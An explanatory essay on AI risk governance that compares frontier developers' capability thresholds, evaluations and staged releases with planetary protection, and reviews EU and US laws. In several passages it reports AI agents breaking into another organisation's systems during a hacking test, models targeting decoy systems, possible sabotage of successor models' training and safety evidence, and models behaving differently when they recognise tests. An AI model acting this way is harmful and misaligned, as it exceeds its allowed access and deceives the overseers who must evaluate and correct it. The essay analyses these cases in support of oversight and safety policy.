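*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that experts disagree on how likely a loss of control is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put it at roughly 10–20%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

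| Source | Estimate | Compared with a total of one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | About 4 times higher |
| AI experts in the tournament, median | 3% | 30 times higher |
| AI researchers in the survey, median | 5% | 50 times higher |
| Amodei | 10–20% | 100 to 200 times higher |

The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different events, and most of them cover periods much longer than five years. The answers also depend on the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked another group specifically about disasters caused by failure to control AI, the median rose to 10%, even though this is only one way AI could cause such a disaster. These figures are therefore too unreliable to show whether a particular deployment complies with a limit.

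These estimates do show how demanding such a limit would be. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate would probably have to conclude that developers must make AI much safer or slow down to stay within a total of one in 1,000, unless most of the danger lies beyond the five years. Someone who agrees with LeCun would expect developers to meet the limit without doing anything. Choosing a limit would not resolve that disagreement, because each side would put different probabilities into the same chain.

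### Whether planetary protection is a good comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, none of which was a perfect match. The comparison depended on how dangerous AI became, how much it cost to develop, whether there was something physical for governments to control and whether people agreed about the risks.

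The same criteria can be applied to planetary protection, which was not among the four cases. A spacecraft is a physical object that inspectors can swab before launch, and for decades only a few government agencies could send one to another planet. The scientists who wrote the rules shared an interest in finding life. Having a common interest made them similar to the biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Vermeer attributes the success of that pause partly to a small community of researchers who agreed about a narrow set of safety risks.

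AI developers have less in common. They compete for customers, governments want their products for military use, and people disagree about whether the greatest dangers are real. A 2023 call to pause the development of the most powerful models had little effect, and many of its signatories ignored it. A model is also much easier to copy than a spacecraft. American export controls on encryption did not keep determined users from obtaining it, because software and knowledge spread easily.

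These differences weaken the comparison most for enforcement. The arithmetic of a shared total applies to AI as well as to Mars, as does the need to define the event, the unit and the period. But a total works only if someone can count the deployments and stop any that would exceed it. As long as training the most capable models requires large numbers of specialised chips, governments have something physical to monitor. Vermeer warns that this kind of control may become impossible if people can eventually create dangerous models on ordinary computers.

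## Using categories, tests and quarantine for AI deployments

A developer that cannot calculate the chance of a catastrophe can still sort its models by what they can do and attach precautions to each class, much as COSPAR sorts missions by destination. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this with capability thresholds. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

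| Developer | Threshold | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model significantly helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Filters on requests, access controls, rewards for finding weaknesses, security against theft |
| Anthropic | A model replaces the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | The same protections across more uses, and advice to governments on early detection |
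| Anthropic | A model has enough access and skill that it could plausibly commit sabotage with irreversible effects | A published account of its abilities, its inclinations and how staff monitor it |
| Anthropic | AI replaces the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests and published findings |
| OpenAI | "High" ability in a dangerous field | Safeguards before release |
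| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in a dangerous field | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
| Google DeepMind | Set levels of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | A review of the safety case before release and, for AI research, before large-scale internal use |

### Who puts a model in its class

Each company classifies its own models. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals already posing similar risks. At NASA, the directorate that wants to fly a mission also assigns its category, but someone outside the project has to agree.

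The companies also write the definitions. COSPAR has kept the same five categories since 1984, although it has moved worlds between them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised one of the weapons thresholds. Frequent revision lets a company use what it learns, but it also lets the company change a threshold that one of its models is about to reach. Anthropic publishes its revisions, so outsiders can see what changed, though they may not be able to tell why.

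### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic considers its fourth threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, and automated research is a plausible reason. If normal progress multiplied the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81, as much as two normal years.

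In the second case, it was unclear for months whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In August 2026 the company reported signs of an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two, a difference nobody could measure reliably. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had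 not seen the unredacted evidence.

Four days later Anthropic announced, in a filing for its share sale, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about the pace of the company's research.

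Acting on expectations makes sense when a mistake might be permanent. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. By the time benchmark results confirm a faster trend, staff have already finished the research that produced it.

But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than an observation. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions included forecasts for future models. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company free to redact such evidence could also forecast slower progress when it wanted to avoid a stricter class.

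It is also unclear how much crossing the threshold changes. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November decision concerned the company's pace and named no such model, so it may not have triggered that requirement. Anthropic also promises to delay development until it has a strong argument for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

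### OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can either find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

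After more tests, OpenAI gave Astra the rating on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI had never given a model that rating before. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards.

OpenAI's default was fairly strict, like COSPAR's for icy worlds, because it began to act when it could not rule out the danger. Anthropic was less strict in August, when a very uncertain figure just below two put the company below its threshold.

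The requirements of the Critical class are less precise. A lander in COSPAR's strictest class has to meet a limit on spores, whereas OpenAI has to judge that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 such attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 83%. The attacker would still have to get past other filters and monitoring, so this is not the failure rate of the whole system. OpenAI gives no estimate of that rate to compare with a limit.

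### What the tests stand in for

Planners use spore counts as a proxy for the chance that a lander will contaminate Mars, much as AI researchers use evaluations as a proxy for the harm a model might do. Because spores are hardy, counting them gives planners a margin of safety when they check whether cleaning has worked. AI researchers often choose evaluation tasks because a computer can check the answers, which is convenient but offers no similar margin of safety.

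METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. They also concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

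One reason is that as models improve, the test tasks become too short to measure them. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its earlier tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. If the trend continues, the time horizon will reach 216 hours in about 11 months. Timing one person on each of 50 tasks of that length would take more than five years of full-time work.

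METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Similarly, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

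Test scores may therefore overstate what models can do in ordinary research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than those for the companies' work. This gap weakens forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it is less reassuring about dangers such as hacking, where success is easy to check and a model can try many times.

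The numbers are also hard to interpret. Two hundred spores are twice as many as one hundred, but *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has units like this, so a ten-point gain might be a small improvement at one end of a scale and a huge one at the other. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that different ways of handling uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size would shift the date when models cross a fixed threshold by more than four months in either direction.

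Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. On METR's trend, the best models' time horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 in that time. Anthropic will publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Even so, a developer that wants to act before its models cross a threshold has to leave a margin at least as large as the growth it expects before the next test.

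A test can also be too easy to measure everything a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws, so the result didn't show how much more Astra could do. Microbiologists have a similar problem when colonies on a plate grow into each other, but they can dilute the sample and count again. OpenAI had to write a new test using 20 recent flaws, partly because it feared that Astra's training data had included the old answers.

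The tests for AI models can change even after a release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card, the document that describes its safety testing, to say that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it published results on the new versions. Better tests are welcome, but changing them makes it harder to compare one model with the next, whereas laboratories have counted spores in much the same way for decades.

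Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

Outside evaluators are in a weaker position with AI developers than the European Space Agency's auditors are with the laboratories that count spores. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release using ordinary programming access, some information from Anthropic, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR wrote the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR later got much deeper access to study AI research at Anthropic, and in return gave the company the right to redact non-public information.

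These weaknesses are a reason to treat a good result cautiously, but developers can still use tests to find faults in time to repair them. After some of its agents broke into another organisation's systems during a hacking test, OpenAI built decoy targets to see whether its models would do something similar. Without the usual safeguards, Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests in which it was instructed to develop attacks, while Astra never did. This is fair evidence that OpenAI fixed the fault it was looking for, but weaker evidence about faults it has not yet seen.

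### What can still be undone at each stage

Quarantine is useful while people can still stop what is inside from spreading. Containing an AI model gets harder as more people gain access to it.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and its own AI agents | Shut the model down, remove its access, restore earlier code | Theft of the parameters, attacks on outside systems, sabotage nobody notices |
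| Limited access | Selected customers or testers | Remove individual users or withdraw the model | What those users have already learned or done with it |
| Public release on the developer's servers | Almost anyone | Restrict or withdraw the model for everyone | Harm already done, and knowledge that has spread |
| Open-weight release | Anyone with suitable computers | Stop distributing its own copies | Everyone else's copies, including those without safeguards |

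The step to an open-weight release is the largest, because the developer gives up control of the model. At the other three stages, the developer can still withdraw the model, although this does not reverse what people have already done with it. For example, someone who has used a hacking model to find a flaw will still know about the flaw. But if the developer notices the misuse, it can prevent further misuse by withdrawing the model.

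A company can take different abilities of the same model through these stages at different times. OpenAI released Astra to the public in September but at first let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. Its next planned step was to extend access to a programme for people who defend computer systems. This gives defenders a head start if the testers are trustworthy and the limits on everyone else hold.

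### When the danger comes before release

Most safeguards against misuse control what customers can do, so they do not help if a model causes harm while the developer is still training, testing or using it. Similarly, the laboratory in Houston could not contain anything that escaped when the Apollo 11 crew opened their capsule at sea.

This has already happened on a small scale. The agents that broke into another organisation's systems were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Astra was not involved. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in, so customers were better protected from such behaviour than outsiders were from the company's own experiments. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems more thoroughly and expanded monitoring. It held back some larger training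 runs for longer.

Anthropic thinks the danger of sabotage by AI will initially be greatest inside the major AI companies. A model that writes code and runs experiments there might influence how engineers train its successor or distort the evidence they use to judge whether the successor is safe. Shutting down the first model would not repair its successor. Staff could retrain the successor from an earlier version, but only if they discovered the sabotage and knew when it began.

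A review can prevent such harm only if it comes before extensive internal use. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model like Astra from internal use, and it monitors such models' full records of reasoning and action. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. This analysis informs the public, but the model may have been in use for weeks by then.

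Even an early review cannot cover everything, because engineers have to run a model to test it. They can first run it on isolated computers with no access to the company's code or the internet, then add access in steps. Each added permission is a small deployment, and staff can reverse most of these steps if they find a problem soon enough.

### Who has to prove what

NASA needs White House approval before bringing unsterilised Martian soil to Earth. None of the current laws in the European Union, California or New York requires an AI developer to get permission before it uses or releases a model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that companies' own safety frameworks were a foundation for all three, and the laws leave much of the judgement to the companies.

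| Law or proposal | Who decides before release | How the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, which must assess and reduce serious risks | The European Commission can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, under a safety framework it must publish | No power to block a release, but fines for breaking the law |
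| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer, under similar rules | No power to block a release, but fines for breaking the law |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The developer | By showing a court that there is an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | Congress, by banning whole kinds of system | The ban itself |

The EU has the strongest powers of the three, but it would normally use them after a developer had put a model on the market. That may be soon enough for a model on the developer's own servers, but a recall order cannot retrieve an open-weight model from people who have copied it.

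California covers internal use more directly. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use themselves. They must also summarize their assessments of those risks for the state's emergency office, normally every three months. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. New York's law still requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

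In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording imprecise and said it would be rewritten. In its own safety policy, Anthropic recommends a stricter arrangement, in which third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate.

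When the evidence is poor, the decision can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose officials and the developer agree that a model has about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within the next few years. Under the draft bill, the release would go ahead because the officials could not show a court that the catastrophe was imminent. If the developer instead had to show that the chance was below one in 10,000, the agreed estimate would be 100 times too high, and the same evidence would stop the release.

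The government would also depend on the developer for most of its evidence. METR saw much of what Anthropic knew about its own acceleration but could not publish the most informative parts. Officials with the power to demand documents might do better, but they would first need to know what to ask for, and the release they were trying to stop could happen before a court case ended.

Reversing the burden of proof for every model would cause different problems. There is no accepted way to show that a very capable model is safe, so regulators might have to refuse every application, or might give in to pressure and accept weak arguments. Planetary protection officials have an easier task because they can exempt missions to worlds where nothing from Earth could grow. AI regulators could require prior approval only for models above a high threshold, but they would need the power to check how developers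 classify their models, since developers would otherwise have a reason to place them just below the threshold.

Others want to stop the most dangerous work. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) criticises the proposal's breadth and reports that Casar has made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. For the narrower ban, legislators would have to define how much help from AI is too much. Researchers at Anthropic and METR were still unsure whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold by mid-July, even though they had far more information than a court would.

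### The case for releasing models gradually

Supporters of gradual release argue that no test can teach developers as much as real use. Suppose a fault appears once in a million conversations. If a thousand testers each have ten conversations with the model, there is about a 1% chance that any of them will see it. If the public has 100 million conversations, the fault will appear about 100 times, and the developer can correct it. OpenAI has taken this approach to hacking, releasing its first model with High ability in February 2026 and strengthening its safeguards with each launch since.

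This argument is strong for faults that are common enough to appear early and mild enough to survive. It is much weaker if a fault's first appearance could be catastrophic, or if a model behaves well only until it has a better opportunity to cause harm. It also doesn't justify skipping a review before internal use, because the developer learns nothing from the public at that stage.

Delay also has drawbacks, including for safety. While testing Astra, OpenAI found two previously unknown security flaws and began reporting them to the software's maintainers. If defenders had to wait for the model, similar flaws would stay open longer, and an attacker might find them first. OpenAI expects its extra checks to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive work. A delay is easiest to justify if the developer can say what it will use the time to learn or fix, as OpenAI did when it paused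 training to isolate its systems.

The hardest objection is that rivals may not wait. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability, but it dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one of its executives said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that the company is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

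Anthropic's argument depends on how much influence a careful developer has. Suppose the careful developer's work carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a careless rival's work carries a 3% risk if the careful developer drops out. If the careful developer continues, the total risk is lower only if its research, example and lobbying reduce the rival's risk to below 2%. That might happen if the rival copies its safeguards. But its presence could also make the rival hurry, and then pausing would remove the careful developer's own risk and reduce the rival's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in concluding that its presence makes rivals safer, and the effect is hard for outsiders to measure.

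A pause by all the leading developers would avoid this problem. Anthropic told investors that any slowdown would have to cover the whole industry, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Some of its promises depend on other developers showing that they are taking similar care, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are. Inspectors with access to every leading developer could supply some of that information and detect a company that secretly continued development during a pause.
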